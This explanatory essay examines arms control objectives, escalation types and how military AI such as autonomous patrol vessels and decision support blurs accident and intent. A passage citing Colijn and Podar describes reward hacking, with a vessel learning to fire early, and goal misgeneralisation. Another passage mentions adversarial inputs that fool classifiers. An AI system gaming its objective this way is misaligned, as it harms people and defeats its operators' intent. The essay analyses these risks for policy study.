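# The objectives of arms control, and how military AI affects strategic stability and accidental escalation

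## What arms control is for and how escalation is classified

Arms control is restraint that states agree to or reciprocate in making, deploying or using military capabilities. The term covers treaties that cap or ban weapons, as well as looser measures, such as hotlines and advance notice of exercises, which do not limit capabilities but make misunderstandings less likely. Its modern theory dates from around 1960, when American strategists asked how two hostile nuclear powers might avoid a war that neither wanted. Governments have since negotiated limits on nuclear arsenals, missile defences, and chemical and biological weapons.

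Militaries now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, suggest targets and steer weapons. This is a problem for arms control theory, much of which assumes that people start wars and make them worse. If software makes some of the decisions, a confrontation could become more violent without anyone choosing that. Whether AI makes this more likely, and whether arms control could help, depends on what states want from arms control and what counts as escalation.

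### The objectives

One list of objectives written with military AI in mind comes from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous research institute within the UN. Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, name four:

- Stability means removing incentives to attack first, preventing accidental war, and lowering the risk of escalation, intended or unintended, by making military conduct more predictable and transparent.
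- Safety means reducing the risks that come with military operations.
- Legality means compatibility with international law, notably human rights law and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and protects civilians.
- Efficacy means giving states enough incentive that they are likely to implement the controls and behave as the controls require.

Persi Paoli and colleagues call these four objectives "particularly salient" within a vast literature of differing views, but don't present them as an agreed list. Their summary mentions only "military escalation", while the chapter on objectives adds "intended or unintended". The longer wording is more useful because unintended escalation is the main worry about AI.

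*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, gives arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it occurs, and to reduce the political and economic cost of preparing for it. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center think tank, calls these aims "canonical" in a column for the center. The book defines arms control as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that serve these aims. This definition is broad enough to include a private understanding between two defence ministries about how they will use a piece of software. An article in the defence and strategy magazine War on the Rocks criticises many analysts for quoting the definition but failing to apply it.

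Hedley Bull, another early theorist, defined arms control similarly. According to the textbook chapter *Does Arms Control Have a Future?*, he meant any military restraint between potential enemies that serves a common purpose, even while they pursue conflicting goals. Schelling (2005), in an essay first published in 1960, presented this as an escape from the older and narrower idea of disarmament. This was a surprising argument at the time. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, recalls that in the late 1950s, claiming common interests with the Soviet Union could sound soft on Communism. The new school went further and argued that the two sides shared interests in military policy itself, where most people saw the sharpest conflict. It also held that arms control and a sensible defence policy serve the same ends, since the main purpose of nuclear forces was now to prevent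 a war rather than win one.

The two lists overlap most on preventing war and differ on nearly everything else. Schelling and Halperin's aim of making war less likely is nearly the same as UNIDIR's aim of stability, and both cover accidental war.

The most obvious omission from UNIDIR's list is cost. According to Krepon, the Cold War nuclear strategist Herman Kahn accepted saving money as an aim but ranked it low, whereas Bernard Brodie, another founder of the field, had more sympathy for it than for any other stated aim. UNIDIR's list also has no objective that directly covers limiting violence once a war has begun. Two objectives partly cover it, since stability includes limiting escalation and legality includes the rules that protect civilians. But a war can be enormously destructive even if it stays within the law and never escalates beyond its opening level. Schelling and Halperin would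 count a measure that made such a war less destructive as a success, but it is hard to see where it would fit on UNIDIR's list.

Schelling and Halperin do not treat safety and legality as separate objectives, as UNIDIR does. Accidents mattered to them mainly because they could lead to war. UNIDIR counts it as a safety failure when a targeting system leads a unit to fire on its own side, even if no adversary learns of it. The legality objective also covers civilians, whom the law requires both sides to protect but a bargain between two adversaries might ignore.

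Stability, safety and legality are goods that a control might secure, while efficacy concerns whether states will adopt the control and whether it will change what they do. A rule that every government obeys has efficacy, but it achieves nothing if it restrains nothing dangerous. A ban that would greatly improve stability also achieves nothing if no major power will sign it. Safety might be traded against legality, but efficacy can't be traded against safety in the same way, because how much a control delivers of its other benefits depends on its efficacy.

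Brodie made a similar distinction in 1976 between objectives and the tests they should meet. He asked that the objectives of arms control be consistent with one another, worth achieving, and "in some degree achievable". Applying these tests, he argued that war between the superpowers was extremely unlikely and that arms control could do little to change the odds. If he was right, stability is a poor reason for negotiating anything. But his argument rested on a judgement about two particular states with large arsenals and long practice in watching each other, so it doesn't automatically apply to new technologies or to other pairs of rivals.

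A more cynical reading is that states use arms control to gain an advantage over their rivals. John Maurer's essay *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) treats this as one of three purposes, each based on a theory of why wars happen. People who blame arms makers and the militarist culture around them want disarmament, those who blame certain kinds of weapon want stability, and those who blame certain kinds of state want advantage, meaning limits that bind the dangerous state more tightly than its peaceful rivals. In the naval agreements between the world wars, for instance, the United States and Britain held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of theirs. Maurer argues that successful agreements usually served several of these purposes at once, and his main example is the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missile defences.

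UNIDIR's four objectives include neither disarmament nor advantage, and the omission of advantage is the more serious gap. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, observes that great powers have often used arms control to codify a lead they already hold, and she thinks it is now virtually impossible to separate arms control from competition in the new military technologies. UNIDIR's list is a reasonable guide to what controls on military AI should do, but it doesn't fully explain why governments accept or refuse them. Advantage can, however, be counted under efficacy, as one of the incentives a state weighs.

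### Stability

Strategic stability exists when rival states have little incentive to strike first or to race for new arms.

Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first during a confrontation. It is weaker when weapons give an advantage to the side that shoots first, because each government then has reason to fear that the other will not wait. *The Purposes of Arms Control* repeats the standard contrast between large land-based missiles, which an enemy's missiles can find and destroy, and missile submarines, which are relatively safe from attack. A government whose weapons will survive an attack can wait to see what the other side does.

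Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to build or field new weapons quickly for fear of falling behind. It is undermined by the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour becomes less secure and arms in turn, and both end up worse off. Crisis stability does not guarantee arms-race stability. Two navies with well-hidden submarines may not be tempted to strike first but still compete hard to develop the next generation of sonar.

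UNIDIR's definition of stability covers only crises and escalation, but its discussion is wider. Persi Paoli and colleagues write that AI could also undermine stability if heavier use by some militaries encourages others to build up weapons, or to seek an advantage by developing and deploying them first. Their examples are munitions that can loiter over an area for increasingly long periods and underwater craft with growing autonomy. Both lower the cost and risk to the state that deploys them, and a rival might see the deployment as aggressive. It therefore makes sense to interpret the objective as including arms-race stability. Strictly, an arms race is a competition between states for military superiority, in numbers or in quality, but journalists often use "AI arms race" for any rivalry over AI, including rivalry between companies.

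*The Purposes of Arms Control* cites critics who question whether stability is a workable goal. They doubt that anyone can sort weapons into stabilising and destabilising kinds, or that a state can tell which kind its adversary is deploying. Software probably makes this harder. A program that recognises vehicles in satellite images can help a government check that its rival is keeping a treaty, but it can also help find the rival's mobile missile launchers. An inspector could not tell from the program alone which purpose it served.

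### Three kinds of escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan and colleagues, 2008), a study by the American research organisation RAND Corporation for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. Under this definition, a single bomb on a new sort of target may be escalation, while more bombs of the same sort on the same sort of target need not be.

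Under this definition, escalation is partly a matter of perception, because thresholds exist in the minds of the people involved. In 1995, late in NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, alliance planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target in western Bosnia for purely practical reasons. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not faced cruise missiles in that conflict before, saw their use as a major escalation. Sometimes intelligence cannot identify a threshold in advance, because the government itself does not know how it will regard an act until the act occurs.

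Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder. *Dangerous Thresholds* proposes a treacherous mountainside instead, because nobody climbs a ladder by accident, but states sometimes escalate without meaning to. It then distinguishes three mechanisms of escalation.

Deliberate escalation occurs when a decision-maker knowingly chooses to intensify or widen a conflict. For example, when Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, its leaders hoped to strangle the British war economy and accepted that they were widening the war. Deliberate escalation may be aimed at a direct military gain, as it was here, or meant mainly as a signal that worse will follow.

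Inadvertent escalation happens when one side deliberately takes an action that it does not expect the other side to see as escalatory. The political scientist Barry Posen developed the idea in the 1980s with a hypothetical war in Europe in which NATO, using only conventional weapons, suppressed Soviet air-defence radars and attacked missile submarines in the Arctic. Each operation would make ordinary military sense, but together they might leave Moscow half blind and less and less able to retaliate, and so persuade Soviet leaders that they had to use their nuclear weapons before they lost them. *Dangerous Thresholds* uses the Korean War as its historical example. In late 1950 UN forces pushed deep into North Korea after Washington had considered and dismissed the danger that China would intervene. China did intervene, and two more years of attrition followed. Beijing had tried to warn Washington,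 but too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had missed the message.

Accidental escalation comes from an act that no responsible decision-maker chose. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its long bombing campaign against British cities. Mechanical failure can have the same effect, as can subordinates who misunderstand or ignore what their leaders want. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, as Jervis recounts, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft against Moscow's wishes, and the incident convinced President Kennedy that the situation was too dangerous to continue.

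"Unintended escalation" covers both inadvertent and accidental escalation, but the two need different remedies. Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but they don't stop an adversary that doesn't know it is about to cross a line. *Dangerous Thresholds* therefore recommends that states find out each other's thresholds and declare their own. To prevent accidents, it recommends reliable equipment, clear rules of engagement, training and firm command. The remedies can also conflict. For instance, putting forces on higher alert may deter an attack but give tired crews more opportunities for error.

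Real events can combine these types of escalation. A leader who orders a strike because of a false report of an enemy attack has escalated deliberately, in the sense that he knowingly chose the strike. But nobody chose the error that led to it, and *Dangerous Thresholds* accepts that such a case resembles accidental escalation. The case matters for AI because software could produce the false report. It is also closely related to UNIDIR's claim that AI in military decision-making blurs the line between safety and stability.

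Terminology varies across the literature. Jervis uses "inadvertent" for any war that states could have avoided without giving up their core values, which would include wars that someone ordered deliberately. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* uses "inadvertent" for wars that break out without policymakers' authorisation, which is closer to what RAND calls accidental. The paper argues that incidents can escalate a crisis, but that history offers few examples of wars that began without such authorisation. This suggests that when accidents lead to war, they usually do so through a human decision. Unintended escalation is still a concern, because an accident can worsen a crisis or make an existing war more violent without starting a war by itself.

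### Four military uses of AI

AI is what Persi Paoli and colleagues call an enabling technology, not a weapon in itself. Much of what armed forces do with it, such as logistics and translation, has little bearing on escalation, but four uses do bear on it.

Autonomous weapons are weapons that, once somebody has activated them, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

Decision support systems classify, predict or recommend while a human formally decides. Commanders can use them to interpret surveillance data, choose targets, plan operations and predict an adversary's next move. UNIDIR's study focused mainly on these systems, partly because they had received little attention in arms control until then.

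Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. In these systems, AI can search sensor data for signs of an attack and help bring that information to the leaders who would decide on a response. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, while head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that nobody was a stronger proponent of AI across the department than he was, but that nuclear command was the one area where he paused.

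Cyber agents are AI programs that look for weaknesses in computer networks and exploit or repair them, choosing many of the steps themselves. Péczeli counts AI-enabled cyber operations among the non-nuclear capabilities that could destabilise relations between nuclear powers, largely because modern nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems depend on computers for almost everything they do.

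These uses overlap. A program that flags a possible missile launch is part of early warning, and it is also decision support for a head of state who may have only minutes to judge whether the warning is real.

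## How delegating decisions blurs the line between accident and intent

UNIDIR's claim that AI blurs the line between safety and stability takes up only a few sentences of *Modernizing Arms Control*. Persi Paoli and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. With traditional physical systems, safety is about the risk of mishaps.
2. Stability is about escalation.
3. People who discuss escalation usually assume that it is intentional, because they assume that humans make the final decisions.
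4. Militaries are handing more authority to AI systems, and the people who operate these systems may know too little about them.
5. Escalation may therefore be the unintended result of algorithms behaving unpredictably, and nobody can presume that it was intentional in the same way as before.

The third step is the weakest, because strategists worried about accidental war long before anyone worried about military AI, and UNIDIR's own definition of stability includes preventing it. It would be fairer to say that strategists treated accidents as interruptions, in which a radar fault or a disobedient officer disturbed a process that humans otherwise controlled.

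If UNIDIR means only that mishaps can cause escalation, the claim is true but old. Puscas makes this causal claim in a later UNIDIR report, *AI and International Security*. Puscas lists safety failures and escalation as separate risks, then warns that a system lacking robustness can quickly malfunction in ways that lead states to miscalculate and escalate. On this account, safety failures can cause escalation but remain distinct from it.

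Once software has authority to act, a weapon can be in working order, have permission to fire, and still do something its owner did not want. It is unclear whether to classify such an event as an accident or a decision.

### Four questions about intent

Asking whether an act was "intended" can mean asking any of these questions:

- Did a commander choose this particular act?
- Did a commander choose the rule that produced it?
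- Did anyone foresee the result?
- Can the adversary tell?

When a captain orders a gun crew to fire, the answers usually go together. Delegation separates them.

Suppose an uncrewed patrol vessel guards a disputed strait. Its navy has authorised it to respond to hostile acts with gunfire without waiting for headquarters, because an enemy could jam the radio link or strike before anyone ashore replied. A rival coastguard cutter swerves towards the vessel to avoid a fishing boat. The vessel's software classifies the swerve as the start of an attack, and the vessel fires, killing two sailors.

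A commander chooses the rule an autonomous weapon follows, but not each shot it fires. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, note that people make many critical decisions about force well before anyone activates a weapon. They add that the link between a human's command and the weapon's actions may become less direct if the machine must make many complex "decisions" to carry it out. But people decide whether a more capable machine gets more autonomy.

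Foresight is harder to judge, because the navy knew its software could misclassify a boat but not that it would misclassify this cutter that morning. Spazian and colleagues call this the "known unknowns" paradox. All autonomous systems fail, so their users have grounds to expect harm even though they can't predict when or how it will happen.

If an uncrewed warship kills two of a rival country's sailors, the rival government can't see whether an officer ashore gave the order or the software fired on its own. Altmann and Sauer (2017) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that autonomy is essentially a matter of software, perhaps no more than a checkbox on a screen, so an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one may look identical from outside. Blaming the software won't settle the matter, because a government that had meant to fire could say the same thing.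 Even if the rival believes the explanation, it will be only partly reassured, since every other vessel with the same software might do the same.

The table compares this shot with two more familiar ones.

| | A captain orders the shot | An electrical fault fires the gun | The vessel misreads the swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a commander choose this act? | Yes | No | No |
| Did a commander choose the rule behind it? | Yes | There was no rule | Yes |
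| Did anyone foresee the result? | Usually | No | Only as a general possibility |
| Can the adversary tell? | Usually | Perhaps, after an inquiry | Not from the shot itself |

Each of the three escalation labels fits part of the case. "Deliberate" fits the grant of authority, since the navy knew it was permitting lethal force in a tense area. But the navy meant to permit force in response to attacks, and there was no attack. "Inadvertent" fits the deployment if the navy saw the patrol as routine and the rival saw it as a provocation. The label doesn't fit the shot, because inadvertent escalation requires an act that somebody chose.

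"Accidental" is the best single label for the shot, since no responsible decision-maker chose it. But the label can suggest the wrong remedy. People usually respond to accidents by repairing equipment or retraining crews, and here the equipment may have met its specification. In a variant of this case, the cutter really does make a threatening run and the software classifies it correctly, but any human captain would have held fire because the two governments were due to open talks that afternoon. Engineers would find no fault to repair, so it would be hard to call the shot a safety failure, but it could still wreck the talks and start a wider fight.

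Some scholars worry more about inadvertent escalation. In a 2022 article, James Johnson revisited Cold War theory to ask how AI-enabled conventional weapons might push nuclear-armed rivals into escalation that neither expected. He examined the fog of war, the security dilemma and military doctrine, which all shape how each side interprets the other's moves. On this view, the vessel's shot matters less than what the rival's leaders believe it means. But *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues from history that leaders rarely stumble into wars that nobody authorised. If that is right, AI might cause many more incidents without causing many more wars. The patrol-vessel case fits either view, because the rival government still has to decide how to respond.

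### Why the vessel is hard to predict

None of this would matter much if the navy could predict what the vessel would do. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, published by IEET, an American technology-ethics institute, treats predictability as a matter of degree that could in theory be expressed as a probability. A weapon is predictable to the extent that it does what people expect within the task it was designed for.

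Holland Michel (2020), in the UNIDIR study *The Black Box, Unlocked*, pairs predictability with understandability. AI should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand. A system can have one quality without the other. The vessel might behave perfectly in a thousand trials because all the harmless boats were painted white, without anyone noticing this. Or engineers might fully understand a simple rule but be unable to predict what it will do, because they don't know what situations it will meet. Spazian and colleagues, drawing on Holland Michel's study, add that neither quality is static or universally measurable. Both depend on the surroundings and on how well users can understand the system, so a laboratory can't certify a vessel as permanently predictable.

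A classifier that scores well in tests can still raise mostly false alarms, even if conditions never change. Suppose the vessel's classifier is right 99% of the time, for hostile and harmless approaches alike, and that one approach in a thousand is hostile. Out of 100,000 approaches, 100 are hostile and the classifier catches 99 of them. But it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about ten in every eleven boats it flags are harmless. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever real attacks are rare.

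The navy can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the vessel fires, but the vessel will then miss more real attacks. Whoever sets this threshold decides how much risk to impose on harmless crews to stop an attack. On a crewed ship, senior officers and ministers argue over that question as part of the rules of engagement, but in software, a contractor may adjust the threshold to pass an acceptance test. This is probably the most practical way AI blurs the line between safety and stability, because whoever adjusts the technical setting also sets policy on escalation.

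A machine-learning system infers its behaviour from examples, however, and it can make surprising errors when conditions differ from them. *Known Unknowns* (UNIDIR, 2021) explains that autonomous systems need data from their surroundings that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to develop and test them. War makes these requirements harder to meet. A crisis may be the worst case, because the vessel has learned from peacetime traffic and the rival's crews are now behaving in ways they never did then.

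More testing helps, but it can't cover every situation a complex system might meet in a complex environment. Cockburn (2025), of the engineering firm Synoptix, describes how difficult it is to plan for every operating case and observes that short decision times further raise the risk of failure. According to Spazian and colleagues, redundant components added as safeguards may instead make a system more complex, or may undermine human oversight by encouraging automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

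Errors are easier to anticipate in a system whose workings people can inspect. If an older weapon fires at anything that approaches above a set speed and within a set range, an engineer can work out which harmless objects would trigger it. A deep-learning classifier has no such list of conditions to read, because its behaviour depends on a very large number of values set during training, which are largely opaque even to its developers. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises existing treaties and principles for not distinguishing between these two kinds of weapon, although the newer kind may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions and escalate a conflict through unpredictable outputs.

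Training can also instil the wrong objective. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a white paper for the advocacy group Encode Justice, list two ways this can happen. In reward hacking, a system scores well on its measure of success without doing what its designers wanted. For instance, a vessel rewarded for ending confrontations quickly might learn to fire early. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it elsewhere. A vessel meant to deter attackers might instead learn to keep boats away from itself. Colijn and Podar are campaigners describing possible mechanisms, and their list does not show how often such failures would occur in a well-tested weapon.

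An adversary can cause errors on purpose. Persi Paoli and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers made an image classifier identify a plastic turtle as a rifle, and put tape on a stop sign so that another program misread it. People often can't detect such manipulation. This complicates the question of intent, because a third party who wanted a clash could try to make the cutter look hostile to the vessel's software. If that worked, the vessel would fire a shot that the third party intended but the vessel's own navy did not.

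Rival systems can also interact. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of armed drones deployed close together during a crisis, with software that must react to signs of attack within a split second. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, or a sudden movement by one swarm, could prompt a counter-attack, and the other side's software would then respond. Altmann and Sauer argue that neither military could test this encounter beforehand. That seems right, since no military would lend its combat software to a rival for joint trials. Even if each side knew its own system very well, it might not know how the two would behave together.

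### When a human still decides

Putting a person back in charge doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the patrol vessel has a crew and the software only advises the captain. The software labels the cutter hostile, the captain has seconds to decide, and she orders the shot. A human has now chosen the act, but she did so because of a classification that she didn't make and may not have been able to check. She is in a similar position to a leader who retaliates after a false warning.

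Persi Paoli and colleagues acknowledge that bad information has always led to bad decisions, but they see a greater danger when people hand over significant parts of a decision to a system or don't understand what it can and can't do. *Modernizing Arms Control* groups seven limitations of decision support systems under the technology, its users and its environment. Three apply in much the same way to the captain's screen and the uncrewed vessel: errors in changed conditions, deception by an adversary, and unexpected interactions between systems. The other four deserve more attention here.

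Many military tasks lack a clear measure of success. A vehicle either is or is not a tank, but "hostile action" has no sharp boundary, and one observer may see hostility where another sees help. Software that identifies hostile action has to favour one interpretation. A captain who hasn't been taught this may mistake a debatable interpretation for an observed fact.

Algorithms also reproduce the biases in their data and assumptions. If past patrols recorded one country's fishing boats as suspicious more often than another's, a system trained on those records would probably do the same. Designers can correct for some biases, but often only by making others worse.

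People often trust an AI system's output too much (automation bias) or reject it simply because it came from an algorithm (algorithmic aversion). Telling crews to be more sceptical is not a complete solution, because a captain who ignores a correct warning can also cause a disaster.

*From Black Box to Watchtower*, a United Nations University article, warns that governments already use AI to assess threats and that these systems often produce probabilities without explanations. If the captain's screen shows an 87% chance of hostile intent, she can't tell whether the program reacted to the cutter's course or to glare on a camera lens. Military secrecy makes the problem worse, because methods for examining AI systems need a lot of access to them, which armed forces are reluctant to give. Persi Paoli and colleagues call the result a "double black box", an opaque system inside an opaque organisation.

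Militaries may also examine decision support less carefully than weapons. In its study, UNIDIR expected armed forces to introduce these tools quickly, often outside the normal process for acquiring weapons, because they aren't weapons and fit into existing routines. The line between decision support and autonomous weapons is also unclear. Conn (2025) argues in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* that it is hard to say when added components turn a human-controlled weapon into an autonomous one. Autonomy alone doesn't show that a system is a problem either. Route planning for a robot is mostly uncontroversial, while using facial recognition to identify human targets is deeply controversial, and some uses of AI outside weapons may create new risks. Whether a human made the final decision is therefore a poor test of whether the escalation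 was intended. What the human knew and how much time there was to doubt it also matter.

### The Flash Crash

Automated systems can interact in ways that nobody chose. Altmann and Sauer recount that in 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. If one program always charges 1% less than its competitor and the other always charges 25% more, the price rises by nearly a quarter with each round, even though either rule might be sensible on its own.

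UNIDIR uses the example of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and securities markets. The commissions themselves expressed no view on its conclusions.

Investors were already nervous that day because of economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. an institutional investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures tied to the S&P 500 share index, to protect shares it already held. The contracts were worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by one of the futures regulator's commissioners (Chilton, 2010). The investor used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's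 *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and soon began reselling them. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price of the futures fell by about 3%. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official findings, which describe a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

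Those trades raised the volume without bringing in many new buyers, and the investor's program sold more when volume rose. For every 1,000 contracts that the fast traders passed among themselves in one minute, the program was set to sell another 90 in the next. By 2:45:28, buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level.

According to IFM, the Institute for Financial Markets, a safety mechanism in the exchange's own software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, just as the price reached its lowest point of the day. Traders could enter or cancel orders during the pause but not complete them. Prices steadied when trading resumed, although some individual shares kept trading at absurd prices, as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. Nearly $1 trillion of market value had disappeared for a few minutes.

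The investor did not intend its selling rule to cause a crash, and Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit". The crash does not seem to have required a malfunction either. The high-frequency traders appear to have traded much as they had on the preceding days, but the market could no longer absorb it. The investor's rule was also very simple. Better explanations of how AI models work would not have prevented this crash, because it arose from how the programs affected one another. UNIDIR's argument therefore applies to any automated forces that react to each other, not only those that use opaque AI.

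But the analogy fails in some important respects. Traders on an exchange follow common rules, and an authority can stop them. Altmann and Sauer stress that international politics has no such authority. The exchanges could also undo some of the damage, whereas the sinking of a ship cannot be undone. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* records that the exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, and that they agreed with the SEC to halt trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved by 10% or more within five minutes.

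These differences make a military version look worse, but others make it look less likely. Trading programs are connected to deal with each other, and they do so thousands of times a second. Two patrol vessels meet only occasionally, and each has to move and aim before it can do harm, which usually leaves some time for a human to intervene. The analogy is closer for drone swarms or automated cyber operations, where actions can follow each other much faster. The Flash Crash is good evidence that reasonable rules can combine to produce a result nobody wanted, but very weak evidence of how often this would happen to armed forces.

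### Mines, standing orders and Perimeter

A sceptic could object that militaries separated the decision to use force from the act itself long before AI. A naval mine sinks whatever ship sets it off, perhaps months after a crew laid it. Sentries follow standing orders on when to shoot, so their commander sets the rule but doesn't decide each shot.

Nuclear powers have delegated decisions in a similar way, with far more at stake. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorized certain senior American commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in defined emergencies if they could not reach him in time. The Soviet Union went further in the 1980s with Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed the leadership. Accounts differ on how automatic it was. Most say that leaders would activate the system in a crisis,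 and that it would then monitor for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, authority would pass to a small crew in a protected bunker, who could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

The objection is right that delegation did not begin with AI. In 1985, nobody could safely presume that every nuclear launch would follow from a fresh decision by a head of state. UNIDIR's argument would fail if it depended on that presumption having held until recently.

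But the patrol vessel differs from these precedents because it has to classify another crew's behaviour as hostile or harmless, and then act on the result, with nobody present who could refuse. A mine also acts without a human, but it responds only to something physical, such as contact or a magnetic field. A sentry has to judge what a stranger intends, but is a person, and can hesitate or decide that the orders don't suit the situation. The same is true of commanders with advance authority and, on most accounts, of the crew in Perimeter's bunker.

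Eisenhower's instructions and Perimeter were for emergencies in which a nuclear attack had probably already begun, so an error, though catastrophic, could occur only in rare conditions. But a patrol vessel would apply its rule every day in peacetime, when an error could start a war.

Automatic defensive weapons are a closer precedent. Some can already detect and shoot down incoming missiles or mortar shells without human involvement. Altmann and Sauer call them automatic because they repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits and in fairly controlled surroundings. They reserve "autonomous" for systems that operate for long periods in open and changing environments. They concede that many real weapons fall in between, so the change AI brings is mostly one of degree. The less a designer can specify in advance what will trigger a weapon, the less a commander knows about the rule he or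 she is approving.

The nuclear record may even support UNIDIR's concern. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, argues that designers of nuclear command systems helped avoid catastrophe by using conservative techniques and keeping software out of critical functions. If she is right, earlier delegation was tolerable partly because its designers kept it simple, and we can infer little from its record about how safe delegating to machine learning would be.

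## What theories of crisis stability predict

No government is publicly known to have gone through a nuclear crisis with machine learning in its command system, so most predictions about such a crisis come from theory. Much of that theory goes back to the idea that each side fears an attack, fears that the other side fears one too, and so on. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a small initial risk of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect even between two rational players who both understood this predicament.

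### A model of reciprocal fear

The idea is easier to follow with numbers. The ones below are invented, and they aren't Schelling's.

In a simple model of a crisis, two nuclear-armed states can each strike or wait. If both wait, each scores 0. A state that strikes first scores −4, because the enemy retaliates with its surviving weapons. A state that suffers a first strike scores −10. Both states therefore do best if neither strikes.

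Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that its rival is about to attack. Waiting gives it an average score of −10p, while striking gives it −4 whatever the rival was planning. Striking is better when 10p is greater than 4, so the government strikes if it thinks an attack is more than 40% likely. More generally, the threshold is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first.

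AI could move this threshold in either direction:

| | Striking first | Suffering a first strike | Strike if attack seems likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −4 | −10 | 40% |
| AI makes a first strike more effective | −2 | −10 | 20% |
| AI helps forces survive a first strike | −4 | −5 | 80% |

A government may also strike because it fears the other side's fear. Suppose government A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is bent on attacking. That is below the 40% threshold, so A should wait. But even a peaceful B might attack because it is afraid of A. If A puts the chance of that at 30%, the total risk is 25% plus 30% of the remaining 75%, or 47.5%, and A should strike. B can reason about A in the same way, and once each side realises that the other is doing this, it has reason to raise its 30% estimate. The two could end up at war even if both were peaceful.

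If the suspicions stayed the same but A's threshold were 20%, A would strike first on its initial suspicion alone. At 80%, it would wait even after allowing for B's fear. Trust can also sustain itself, because a state that is confident its rival will wait does best by waiting too. Game theorists call this situation an assurance game, or stag hunt.

The model leaves out a lot. Its leaders can only strike or wait, but real leaders can also disperse their forces, telephone the other side or look for better information. Some real wars begin because a government wants something and expects to win it, whereas nobody in the model gains by attacking. Each state in the model is also a single decision-maker who chooses whether to fight, so an accident in the strict sense, like the uncrewed patrol vessel's shot at the cutter, can lead to war only by frightening a government into starting one.

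The biggest doubt is whether leaders behave like this at all. A president who hears that an attack is 41% likely might well refuse to begin a nuclear war. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites an article by the political scientist Dan Reiter subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen". It therefore seems best to use the model to work out whether a technology raises or lowers the incentive to strike first, and not to treat the percentages as forecasts.

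### Less time to decide

Altmann and Sauer's case against autonomous weapons relies heavily on the false warnings of nuclear attack that both superpowers received during the Cold War. Each time, people double-checked and found the error, which they had time to do because bombers took hours to arrive and missiles between 10 and 30 minutes. Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to remove this safeguard, since a weapon that waits for human approval will tend to lose to one that doesn't.

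Decision time affects p, although it isn't one of the model's payoffs. Suppose an alert leads a government to believe that an attack is 45% likely, and that ten minutes of checking would lower that estimate to 5%. The government will wait if it has ten minutes, but if it has to decide at once, its estimate is still above the 40% threshold, even though neither side's weapons or intentions have changed.

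Citing his 2019 article "When Speed Kills", Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the pressure could spread from conventional war to nuclear forces. If AI speeds up conventional fighting, a government may fear losing before it can make a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. It might then plan to launch on warning, before incoming warheads land, or authorize commanders in advance to fire. Either policy leaves fewer people in a position to stop a mistake. Horowitz adds that people in a hurry fall back on intuitive judgements.

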